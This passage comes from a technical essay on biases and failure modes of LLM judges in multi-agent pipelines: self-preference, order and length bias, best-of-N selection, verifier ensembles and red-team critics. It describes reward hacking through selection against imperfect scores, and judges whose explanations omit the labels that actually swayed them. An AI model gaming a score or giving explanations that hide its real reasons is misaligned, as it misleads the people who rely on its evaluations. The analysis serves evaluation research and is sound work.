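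Judges can favour their own text without being told who wrote it. When Ansari and colleagues labelled each answer with the model that had written it, the average bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Hiding the names therefore does very little to reduce self-preference. Labels are still worth leaving out, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that labelling a text as the judge's own or as another's can bias the verdict in either direction.

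Another possible cause is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and perplexity measures how unexpected a text is under those probabilities. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier work that connects self-preference to perplexity, and work in which judges favoured models that behave like them. Familiarity does not seem to be the whole explanation. Among the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity, Pombal and colleagues still found ratios of 1.48 on code and 1.03 on medical conversations, though the ratio on IFEval was 0.94. Too few of the judges' own outputs had high perplexity for a reliable test on such texts.

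Ansari and colleagues removed the rubric for 100 of the questions and found an average gap of 1.26 places, about the same as with the rubric, so the rubric is not the main source of the bias either. A model's training may shape both how it writes and what it scores highly, and this would apply to closely related models too. On code, GPT-5's ratio for GPT-oss-120B's outputs was 11.91, so replacing a judge with another model from the same developer may not make the judging neutral.

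### Panels of judges and other remedies

A panel of judges from different families can reduce the effect of each judge's bias. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges, one from each family. On code, the ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's outputs and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance.

The remaining 4.18 is probably due more to the difficulty of spotting GPT-5's errors than to self-preference, since four of the five votes came from other models. The panel's ratio for Gemma 3 27B was only 0.41, which suggests that Gemma's errors are easy to spot. If so, its own ratio of 1.03 may conceal some self-preference.

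The five judges also shared some errors, which voting could not remove. On criteria that every model had failed, their wrong passes coincided more often than chance would predict. It is also unclear which judges to choose. Pombal and colleagues credit accurate judges with most of the improvement, but their regression predicts the judges' average self-preference before voting, and more accurate judges had more of it.

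The format of the judgment also affects self-preference. On IFEval, open-weight judges showed much more self-preference when they compared two texts directly than when they scored each text or checked it against a rubric. Seeing both texts together may make it easier for a judge to recognise its own. Checking one criterion per call led to slightly more self-preference than checking all of them at once, but the increase is small enough to accept because separate calls can weaken the halo effect.

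More reasoning does not reliably reduce self-preference. GPT-5's ratio on IFEval stayed between 1.47 and 1.71 at every reasoning setting. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned more, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6, with overlapping margins of error. Roytburg and colleagues likewise found that asking judges to reason step by step reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others.

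### When one model writes every candidate

In most of these experiments, a judge's own text competes with text by other models. When one model fills every role, all the candidates are the judge's own, so the consequences have to be inferred. Suppose the validator adds an undeserved 0.5 points out of 10 to the score of everything it wrote. The ranking of the candidates stays the same, as it would under any uniform leniency.

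The bonus still matters when the pipeline compares a score with a pass mark or with the score of an argument written by a person. In the earlier example, the unorthodox argument would rise from 7.10 to 7.60 and clear a pass mark of 7.5. A person's argument that deserved 8.3 would lose to the orthodox argument, which would rise from 8.05 to 8.55.

The bonus may also differ between candidates. With yes-or-no criteria this is unavoidable, because a judge can wrongly pass only the criteria that a text fails. Suppose one candidate meets all ten criteria and another meets six. A judge that wrongly passes 38% of the criteria that its own output fails, as GPT-5 did on code, would give the weaker candidate about 7.5 points on average. The gap would shrink from 4 points to 2.5, so random errors would be more likely to reverse the order. At GPT-5's 1.9% rate for output from unrelated models, the gap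 would be 3.9 points.

If judges favour familiar wording, the most conventional candidate could also gain an advantage. Suppose an unorthodox argument deserves 7.3 and an orthodox one 7.0, but the validator adds 0.1 to the first and 0.5 to the second because the second is phrased more predictably. The orthodox argument then wins by 7.5 to 7.4. This advantage is a conjecture, since the perplexity results come from comparing different models' texts. A builder could test it by rewriting one argument in more and less predictable language and checking whether the validator's score changes. The same applies to the final judge, which compares versions of one argument after revision. Revision may itself strengthen self-preference.

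### The order of the candidates

Order bias is a tendency to favour a text because of its place in the prompt. It can change the winner even when one model wrote every candidate. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), it is strongest when the candidates are close in quality. Drafts written by one model from the same brief may well be that close.

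A common way to measure order bias is to show a judge each pair in both orders and see how far the first position's share of wins is from one half. Norman and colleagues found that on general chat answers this gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 0.083. A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased, since one that always chose the first text would agree with itself perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 and an order bias of 0.125.

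A judge with little order bias on chat answers can have more on other tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an order bias of only 0.004 on chat answers in Norman and colleagues' test. In *Tampered ML* (2026), where judges compared a research design with a version that contained a planted flaw, it had one of the most visible order effects. When Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one of the two orders, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw in 92% of cases, yet it preferred the flawed design in the other order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of 0.041 on chat answers, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 of its verdicts on summaries that depended on the order, and in 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 order-dependent verdicts, split more evenly between the two positions.

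An average can also hide order effects that run in opposite directions on different questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), answer order had a statistically significant effect on GPT-4.1-mini's judgments for 24 of 29 questions, even though the model favoured the first answer on 17 of the 29, close to an even split.

The usual remedy for order bias is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and call the result a tie if the verdicts differ. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this on 400 pairs of chat answers that people had also judged. This remedy raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 percentage points. Adding a rubric and step-by-step reasoning increased the gain to 7.5 points, and the same combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no clear improvement. All of these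 judges had an order bias of 0.04 or less when they compared identical texts, so the gains may come more from the rubric, the reasoning and the extra ties than from removing order bias.

Chauhan's validator reads three candidates in one call, so reversing their order would leave the middle one in place. Three calls, with the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, put each candidate in each position once, and averaging the scores then cancels any bonus that depends only on position. Scoring each candidate in its own call avoids this bias, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that the order of the score options and of the criteria can also affect a verdict, and it proposes balancing those orders in a similar way. An arbiter also needs the order of its inputs balanced, but Chauhan's read the two systems' arguments in a fixed order.

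### Length and formatting

Measurements of length bias vary widely. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, with values below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik used more controlled pairs, in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Llama had one of the lowest correlations in Norman and colleagues' test, so a judge that shows almost no length bias on ordinary answers may still favor padded ones.

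Judges can have good reason to prefer longer answers. When Soumik cut one answer short so that the longer one was more complete, each of the five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. In Ansari and colleagues' medical test, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, even after controlling for which model wrote it. Completeness was one of the five criteria, so some of that advantage was probably deserved.

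Sensitivity to length may be a bias that LLM judges share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of a text's verbosity correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. People seem to have considered more than word count. A pipeline can avoid much of this problem by asking the generator for candidates of similar length and checking their lengths with ordinary code, though this will not prevent padding within the limit.

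Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges favoured text with formatting such as headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content, with bias scores of 0.40 to 0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Code can convert every candidate to plain text before the validator scores it, which removes this difference.

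Feuer and colleagues offer a way to limit a bias's effect when a builder can measure the bias but not remove its cause. They measure how much an irrelevant change, such as reformatting, moves the judge's scores, then pull the scores towards a common centre and add a controlled amount of random noise, so that a similar change is unlikely to move the results beyond a chosen limit. The adjusted scores correlated with the originals at 0.61 to 0.99. The adjustment makes small differences in score look less certain, but it does not show which candidate the bias favoured, so it cannot correct a wrong choice.

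### Labels that explanations leave out

Statements in the prompt about a text's origin may also affect a judge's choice. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave judges pairs of answers to factual questions, with a line dating one answer to 1950 and the other to 2025. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of cases when it was dated 2025 and in 42% when the dates were swapped. Its explanations never mentioned the dates and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

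*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and more kinds of label. On pairs of short stories, swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" moved the judges' choices by 7 to 45 percentage points, and at most 1.5% of any judge's explanations mentioned the source. Swapping "educated" and "uneducated" moved Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points, and 13% of its explanations mentioned education. On factual questions, it mentioned education in 76% of its explanations, so it could report the label in some settings. Labels for gender and ethnicity had small and inconsistent effects. The judges are now old, and each figure comes from only 100 pairs, but effects this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

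A judge's sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that it ignored irrelevant information. Leaving that information out of the prompt is safer, because a missing label cannot affect the score. In the Founding Fathers system, the names of the three stances could act as labels if they reach the validator with the arguments, but code could replace them with neutral letters. To test whether the names affect scores, a builder could label the orthodox argument "unorthodox" and check whether its score for consistency with Hamilton's principles falls.

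## What happens when the highest-scoring candidate is chosen

Picking the highest-scoring candidate helps only if the judge can correctly rank the candidates for a single question. The usual tests of a judge combine scores from many questions, so a judge can pass them without being able to tell which of three arguments about arms sales is best.

### Agreement across questions and choices within one

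Suppose three answers to an easy question deserve 80, 82 and 84 points, and three answers to a hard question deserve 40, 42 and 44. A judge gives the easy question's answers 84, 82 and 80, and the hard question's answers 44, 42 and 40. Over all six answers, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.99 with the deserved ones because it scores the easy question's answers much higher than the hard question's, as it should, but it still picks the worst answer to each question.

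In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured this effect on 5,000 chatbot questions with four answers each. Llama models wrote the answers, and GPT-5 scored each one from 0 to 100 without seeing the others. Landesberg compared these scores with the dataset's reference scores, which are a proxy for true quality. The correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within questions, after subtracting each question's average from both sets of scores.

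GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. Its recovery was 21.0%, so it achieved about a fifth of the gain that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick. The overall correlation looked better because differences between questions accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in GPT-5's. Most of the agreement between the two sets of scores was about which questions had received good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same question.

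Landesberg then tested five judges on a sample of 500 questions.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-question correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The choice of judge matters a lot, and today's models may do better than any of these. The candidates matter too. In a pilot closer to Chauhan's design, one model wrote all four answers to each question. GPT-4.1-mini's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with the reference, but its recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot had 24 questions, so the recovery figure is very uncertain.

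Easy comparisons can hide the problem. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each question in the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, although it was no better at telling the original four answers apart. For *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) made the comparison harder by planting a single flaw in copies of research reports. The best of 14 judges scored the original above the flawed copy in only 47.5% of cases, with ties counting as failures. Accuracy fell further when the judges had to pick the original from a group with several flawed versions. This is another reason to build the human-labelled sample from the generator's own candidates.

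### How much selection can gain

A simple model shows how the within-question correlation limits the gain. Measure quality and score in standard deviations from the average for the question, and suppose that they jointly follow a bell curve with correlation r. Then

quality = r × score + remainder

where the remainder averages zero and is unrelated to the score. Picking the highest score does nothing to the remainder, so the winner's expected quality is r times its expected score. That expected score is the factor c from the earlier formula, the average highest value among n independent draws from a standard bell curve (0.846 for three draws and 1.03 for four). If σ is the spread of quality among candidates for one question, the expected advantage over a random pick is

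gain = r × c × σ

With three candidates, a perfect judge (r = 1) gains 0.85σ and a judge with r = 0.27 gains 0.23σ. Dividing the second gain by the first cancels c and σ, so in this model recovery equals r for any number of candidates.

In the earlier example of three similar drafts, perfect selection gained 2.7 points out of 100. A judge with r = 0.27 would gain about 0.7 points, which may not be worth the extra calls.

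Most of the judges in the table have a recovery close to their within-question correlation, as the model predicts. In the main test, GPT-5's recovery was 21%, below the predicted 27%. Ties are a likely cause. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to 67% of the pairs. If several candidates tie for first place, the program has to pick one at random. Landesberg gives the example of four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the expected quality of the pick is 0.74, the same as without a judge.

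### Why the winner's score is too high

A candidate can get the highest score because it is good or because the judge overrated it. Picking the highest score favours both good and overrated candidates, so the winner's score tends to be too high even if the judge's scores are right on average across all the candidates.

Suppose each score is the candidate's true quality plus an independent error, with standard deviations of 3 points for quality and 4 for error. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, and the correlation r between score and quality is 3/5 = 0.6. With three candidates, the winner's score is on average 0.846 × 5 = 4.2 points above the group's average, but its quality is only 0.6 × 0.846 × 3 = 1.5 points above. The score therefore overstates the winner's quality by an average of 2.7 points. In this model, the real share of the winner's apparent lead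 is r², or 36% here.

The fraction changes if the judge also compresses or stretches differences in quality. Landesberg's figures imply that when GPT-5 scored one answer 10 points above another to the same question, its reference score was on average about 4 points higher.

A builder can correct the inflation by shrinking the scores towards the average, but this does not change which candidate wins. Landesberg similarly rescaled the scores to match the reference while keeping their order. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average and left recovery almost unchanged.

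The inflation matters most when the pipeline also uses the winning score for something else, such as checking it against a pass mark. The highest-scoring of ten weak drafts is more likely to pass by luck than a single weak draft. Scoring the winner again in a new call, and using only the new score, removes the inflation that comes from random error, but it does not remove a lasting bias, such as a preference for familiar wording.

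### When more candidates make the choice worse

In the simple model, adding candidates always helps, since c rises from 1.03 with four candidates to 2.16 with forty. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found about the same pattern on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Judges scored the answers against criteria written for each question, and the chosen answer beat a single draft by 7.8 points on average with four candidates and 17.2 with forty. The gain grew by a factor of 2.2, close to the 2.1 that the model predicts. However, another language model graded the chosen answers, so any mistakes it shared with the judges would have counted as improvements.

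Choosing the highest-scoring candidate can select a bad argument if a few candidates have a flaw that the judge scores as a strength. Suppose one argument in 20 cites an impressive but invented precedent, and the judge always gives such arguments the top score. The chance of having at least one such argument is 14% with three candidates, 56% with 16 and 87% with 40. A larger search is therefore more likely to find an argument that the judge scores too highly, even though the generator is no worse. This is a form of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect score leads to high scores but poor quality.

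Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, observed this with computer programs. A small Qwen model wrote and judged 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and hidden tests checked whether they worked. Increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 16 raised the judge's approval rate for the selected program from about 47% to 88%, but raised the share that worked only from 27% to 29%. The judge could only accept or reject programs, not rank the accepted ones, which may have limited the benefit of extra candidates. A larger judge from the same family also overrated the selected programs, by 38 percentage points compared with the small model's 59.

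Zhang and colleagues' judges had a list of what a good answer should contain, whereas Zhou's had only the problem and the program. Chauhan's validator is somewhere in between, because it has a rubric but no facts to check an argument's claims against. It chooses among only three candidates, so it has few chances to pick one that scores high because of the validator's errors. A builder who raised the number to 40 would need to check the winners against something other than the validator's scores.

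To reduce overrating, Zhou made the judge commit to its own solution before assessing the candidate. This cut the larger judge's overrating to 23 points but raised the small judge's to 64, because most of the small judge's own solutions were wrong. The method is hard to apply to policy arguments, since two good answers to the same question may have little in common.

Generating new drafts until one passes has a similar risk. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had people check mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. On problems where two attempts were enough to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, 28% of the accepted solutions were wrong, compared with 49% on problems that needed five to eight attempts. This is probably because attempts at hard problems produce fewer good solutions, while the verifier still accepts some of the bad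 ones. For example, if a verifier accepts every good solution and 10% of bad ones, 9% of accepted solutions are bad when half of all attempts are good, and 66% are bad when only 5% of attempts are good. If Chauhan added a loop with a minimum score, an argument that passed on the eighth attempt would deserve more suspicion than one that passed on the first.

One remedy is to choose at random among the candidates, giving those with higher scores a better chance, so that a candidate with an inflated score is not chosen automatically. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots and found a modest benefit. The right amount of randomness depended on the type of error and on whether the goal was safety or task success.

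### Pairwise comparison and finer scales

Asking the judge which of two candidates is better can break most of the ties that separate scoring produces. Landesberg tested this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of answers. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflated recovery. But easy pairs cannot explain the whole improvement. On 3,662 pairs that had tied under separate scoring although the reference preferred one answer, GPT-5 chose that answer 78.5% of the time when it compared the two directly.

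Pairwise comparison gave mixed results with four candidates. In an exploratory analysis of incomplete pairwise verdicts, recovery was 51.3%, compared with 20.7% for separate scores. But when the judge compared every pair, recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 questions, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 questions, while the models processed more than twice as much text. These small samples may not be typical, since GPT-5's 79.8% is almost four times its recovery in the main test. Pairwise comparison can also increase self-preference, which is another reason to try both formats on real candidates before choosing one.

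A finer scale helps only if the judge spreads its scores across it. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that Qwen3-235B put most of its scores for mathematical solutions near 10 on a 10-point scale, while two GPT-OSS models used much more of the range. In a simulation by Landesberg, going from 5 possible scores to 20 raised recovery from 40.8% to 54.9%, but a continuous scale added only 2.7 percentage points more. Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. This reduced ties in all eight settings but did not consistently make the judgments more accurate, so a finer scale may break a tie in favor of the wrong candidate.

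Another approach averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the judge model assigns to it. Suppose the judge gives one argument an 8 with probability 60% and a 9 with probability 40%, and gives another an 8 with probability 60% and a 7 with probability 40%. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the averages are 8.4 and 7.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends using these averages because the single score discards the difference. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that such averages usually did better than single scores, though the best scale varied with the judge and the dataset.

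If the provider does not reveal the probabilities, a builder can ask for several scores and average them. Landesberg did this with five scores per answer on 500 questions. The share of questions with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the judge's mistakes had causes other than ties. Rescoring only the top two candidates, and only when their scores were close, reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per question instead of 20.

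### Combining several judges

Repeated scores from one judge share its biases, so combining different judges may help a builder more. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 verifiers, including LLM judges and reward models (models trained to score answers). They had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, then used the verifiers' combined score to choose which answer to keep.

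The Weaver system turns each verifier's score into a yes-or-no vote, discards the least useful verifiers and gives more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate. It needs very few labelled answers because it estimates accuracy from how often each pair of verifiers agrees. If two verifiers make independent mistakes, they can agree much more often than chance only if both are fairly accurate, but a shared bias can produce the same agreement.

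| Method | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Simple average of ten highly rated reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 91.9% |

If the first answer is treated as a random pick, Weaver's recovery was about 82% and the simple average's was 3%. Weaver used more verifiers than the simple average in the table, so weighting does not explain the whole difference. When both methods used the same verifiers, weighting added 2.4 to 10.1 percentage points.

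These questions all have a correct answer, so a verifier's accuracy is much easier to estimate on them than on policy arguments. The gains also shrank as Saad-Falcon and colleagues added verifiers, because the new ones tended to make the same mistakes on hard questions. In Zhou's experiments, all three judges in a panel accepted the same 16.4% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the share expected if their errors were independent. Selecting the candidate with the highest combined score favours candidates that benefit from these shared errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which combining reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

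### Ranking and filtering

A pipeline can also use a judge to remove bad candidates before it chooses among the rest. This is riskier than ranking because a good candidate, once removed, cannot win. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, tested a filter on word problems about costs and capacities, which language models had to turn into equations for a solver. The filter altered a number in each candidate and rejected the candidate if its result changed too little. On one set of problems, with eight candidates each, choosing the most common answer was right 43.6% of the time, and filtering first reduced this to 29.8%. In a separate test, the filter rejected 54.9% of correct candidates.

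Li and Hai also built a more careful set of tests, but on another set of problems, removing every candidate that failed one still lowered accuracy, from 39.3% to 36.4%. Halving a candidate's vote for each failed test did less harm, leaving accuracy within 1.2 points of the plain vote.

An LLM judge showed the same contrast. When DeepSeek-V4-flash ranked the candidates, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 43.9%, the best result of any method on those problems. But it also flagged 35.6% of the candidates that gave the right answer. Some of these had real faults and reached the right answer by accident, but a filter based on the judge's verdicts would probably still have removed many good candidates.

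The pipeline is most likely to lose every good argument when good candidates are rare. If a filter wrongly removes 36% of good arguments and only one of three candidates is good, the pipeline loses its only good argument 36% of the time. If all three are good and the filter's mistakes are independent, it loses all of them only about 5% of the time.

For Chauhan's pipeline, a hard filter makes most sense for faults that ordinary code can check, such as a quotation that does not appear in the Researcher's dossier. For faults that depend on the validator's opinion, a penalty in the weighted score is safer, because a good argument can then survive one mistaken objection. The pipeline could still have a minimum score. If all three candidates fell below it, the program could keep the top scorer and flag it for a human reader, so that an overly strict validator would not leave the pipeline with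 nothing.

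## How the red team tests an argument and how the argument is revised

After the validator picks an argument, the pipeline looks for faults in it. Chauhan divides this work among the red team, the Strategist and the final judge.

### From objection to revised argument

The red team first lists possible attacks, which can be flaws in the argument's own logic or counterarguments the other founders might raise. It then simulates how the original founder would defend himself against each attack, and reports the one that was hardest to answer.

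The Strategist writes three replies to that attack: a direct rebuttal, a reframing that makes the flaw seem less important, and a concession that admits the flaw but argues that the benefits outweigh it. For example, if the attack on an argument for selling arms is that the weapons may reach hostile groups, the rebuttal might argue that past buyers kept control of their weapons. The reframing might treat the risk as minor compared with industrial strength. The concession might accept that some weapons will reach those groups but argue that the gain to industry is greater.

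The final judge works each reply into the argument, compares the three revised versions with the original on persuasiveness and resilience to criticism, and picks one. Some of the finished answers show traces of this process. In his answer on annexation, Jefferson comes close to a direct rebuttal. He responds to Madison's theory that a large republic can be stable by saying that it assumes a voluntary union, which forced annexation would violate. Hamilton comes closer to a concession in his answer on arms sales, where he admits the dangers but denies that they outweigh the need for industrial development.

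The final judge receives the original argument and the three replies, but not the red team's own statement of the objection, so it has to judge resilience from texts written to make the objection look weak. No stage attacks the revised version, although a revision can introduce a new weakness. For example, once Hamilton admits that some weapons will go astray, a critic can ask how many. A second attack, on the chosen version, would take two more model calls.

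### A critic that must always object

The red team has to report a vulnerability in every argument, including sound ones. Suppose 40 of 100 arguments have a serious flaw and the red team finds it in 32 of them. It reports the wrong problem in the other eight and a minor or nonexistent one in the 60 sound arguments, so only 32 of its 100 reports correctly identify a serious flaw.

Suppose instead that the critic is allowed to report nothing, and does so for 30 of the 60 sound arguments. It then makes 70 reports, of which the same 32 are real. The table also shows the results if only 10 arguments are flawed and the critic's error rates stay the same.

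| Flawed arguments out of 100 | May the critic report nothing? | Reports | Real flaws reported | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | No | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| 40 | Yes | 70 | 32 | 46% |
| 10 | No | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 10 | Yes | 55 | 8 | 15% |

As generators and validators improve, fewer flawed arguments reach the red team, so a larger share of the flaws it reports will be false alarms, even if the red team gets no worse.

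The forced reports are in one sense true, because every argument has a weakest point, but they do not show the later stages whether that point matters. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to measure this. Experts rated critiques of arguments on several qualities, including centrality (how much the argument depends on the point under attack) and strength (how far the attack succeeds). Multiplying centrality by strength gives a rough measure of how much a critique damages the argument.

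One example is an argument for approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. The critique points out that voters still have to think strategically, for instance about whether to approve a second choice who might beat their first. Four experts rated the critique's strength between 0.55 and 0.94 out of 1, but rated its centrality no higher than 0.5 because the argument has other supports. Their overall ratings were between 0.27 and 0.35. If the red team reported both strength and centrality, the pipeline could skip the revision when the product of the two is low.

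### How often critics miss flaws or invent them

The clearest measurements come from computer code, because tests can show whether a program works. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and buggy programs and asked whether each program met its written requirement, without letting the models run it. On one benchmark of 164 problems, GPT-4o rejected 43 correct programs and accepted 4 buggy ones when it had to give only a verdict. When it also had to explain each rejection and supply a fix, it rejected 120 correct programs and accepted no buggy ones. The share of its rejections that were right fell from 79% to 58%.

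Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed less, rejecting 26.2% of correct programs with the short prompt and 36.0% with the long one. The long prompt asked for the verdict first and for reasons only if the verdict was negative, so the request for reasons alone apparently made both models stricter. Chauhan's red team is pushed harder toward finding fault, because it cannot report that an argument has no flaws.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 of the models' explanations for rejecting correct code. In nearly half, the models claimed a logic error, often without giving a case in which the program would fail. In another 14%, they relied on a requirement that was not in the task. A red team prompt could guard against both faults by requiring the exact sentence under attack and a specific situation in which the argument's conclusion would be wrong.

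Some models may be better critics than others. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), models checked database queries for defects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected 85% of the defective queries and wrongly flagged 5 of 15 correct ones. A DeepSeek reasoning model detected 89% and wrongly flagged none. With so few correct queries, the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant, but it suggests that a critic can raise fewer false alarms without missing more flaws.

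Policy arguments have no test suite, so the expert ratings from Cooper and colleagues are closer to Chauhan's case. Their 951 critiques cover subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety. One argument claims to derive a moral conclusion from two purely factual premises, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true. One critique mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when the premise only describes what she believes. The three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The better objection is that the second premise makes a moral claim, since it counts her moral beliefs as true, and the experts rated that one between 0.95 and 1.

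Models that were newer when the dataset was built ranked critiques better. The main measure was the share of comparisons between critiques that a model got wrong, weighted by how far apart the expert ratings were. Random ranking scored 0.173, GPT-4o 0.146 and GPT-5 0.080, so GPT-5's error was slightly less than half that of random ranking. Extra reasoning before the verdict sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The red team faces a similar task when it picks its most damaging attack, and it may often choose a plausible one over a sound one.

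Critiques written by models were disproportionately weak in this dataset. The researchers deliberately included many critiques on which their best LLM judges disagreed, so the dataset does not give a fair estimate of how often models write weak ones.

Adding critics may not stop a false claim from being accepted. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some of them instructed to attack the finding, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single test of the software disproved the flaw, which the agents' arguments had failed to do.

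Researchers have been trying to train better critics since *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* in 2022. By 2024, CriticGPT used human feedback to improve ChatGPT's critiques. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pooled critiques from four models because a single model often described flaws inaccurately. They had each model write its critique separately because early trials showed that one model's critique could easily sway another's.

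Lan and colleagues checked their preference between two critiques by having four small models revise the text with each one. They kept the pair for training only if the preferred critique also led to better revisions. A builder could test a red team similarly by having people compare revisions written with and without its objection.

### One model as attacker, defender and referee

Chauhan's red team generates the attacks, the defences and the verdict on both, so any fact the model lacks is missing from all three. If the model has wrongly learned that the Jay Treaty contained a certain clause, it will not attack an argument for citing the clause, and it may rely on the clause in the defence. Cai and colleagues point out more generally that exchanges between agents can expose disagreements, but that closely related agents may share the same error.

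The red team picks the attack with the weakest defence. A defence can be weak because the attack is strong or because the model happened to write a poor one, so this rule also favours attacks that were just answered badly, just as picking the highest-scoring candidate favours overrated ones.

Suppose an argument has one serious flaw that deserves 6 out of 10 for severity, and the model also lists minor objections that each deserve 3. The model's ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. With one minor objection on the list, the serious flaw gets the highest rating 86% of the time. That falls to 61% with five minor objections and about 49% with ten. A longer list is more likely to include the serious flaw, but also more likely to have a minor objection rated above it. A builder could reduce the errors by writing each defence in a separate call and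 rating the top few objections again.

The red team also attacks only the winner. This saves calls, but it means the validator compares the candidates before the red team has looked for objections to any of them. In the earlier worked example, the orthodox argument beat the pragmatic one by 8.05 to 7.85. If the red team attacked both, and the program subtracted 1 point for a serious objection to the orthodox argument and 0.3 for a minor objection to the pragmatic one, the pragmatic argument would win by 7.55 to 7.05. Attacking all three candidates would add four calls to the pipeline's 14.

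Comparing objections in this way also makes it less harmful to require the red team to raise one every time, because trivial objections lower every candidate's score by about the same amount. But the severity ratings also contain errors. When candidates are only 0.2 points apart, a single objection can change which one is selected, even if the objection is a false alarm and the original choice was right.

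### Opposing advocates and a jury

One alternative is to give the two sides of a dispute to separate model calls. Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2026) do this in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, a system for deciding which of two answers is better. Advocates argue for each answer, a judge scores their arguments against a rubric, and a jury reads the whole transcript and votes. Each juror has a persona, such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur. The judge's scores break any tie in the jury's vote.

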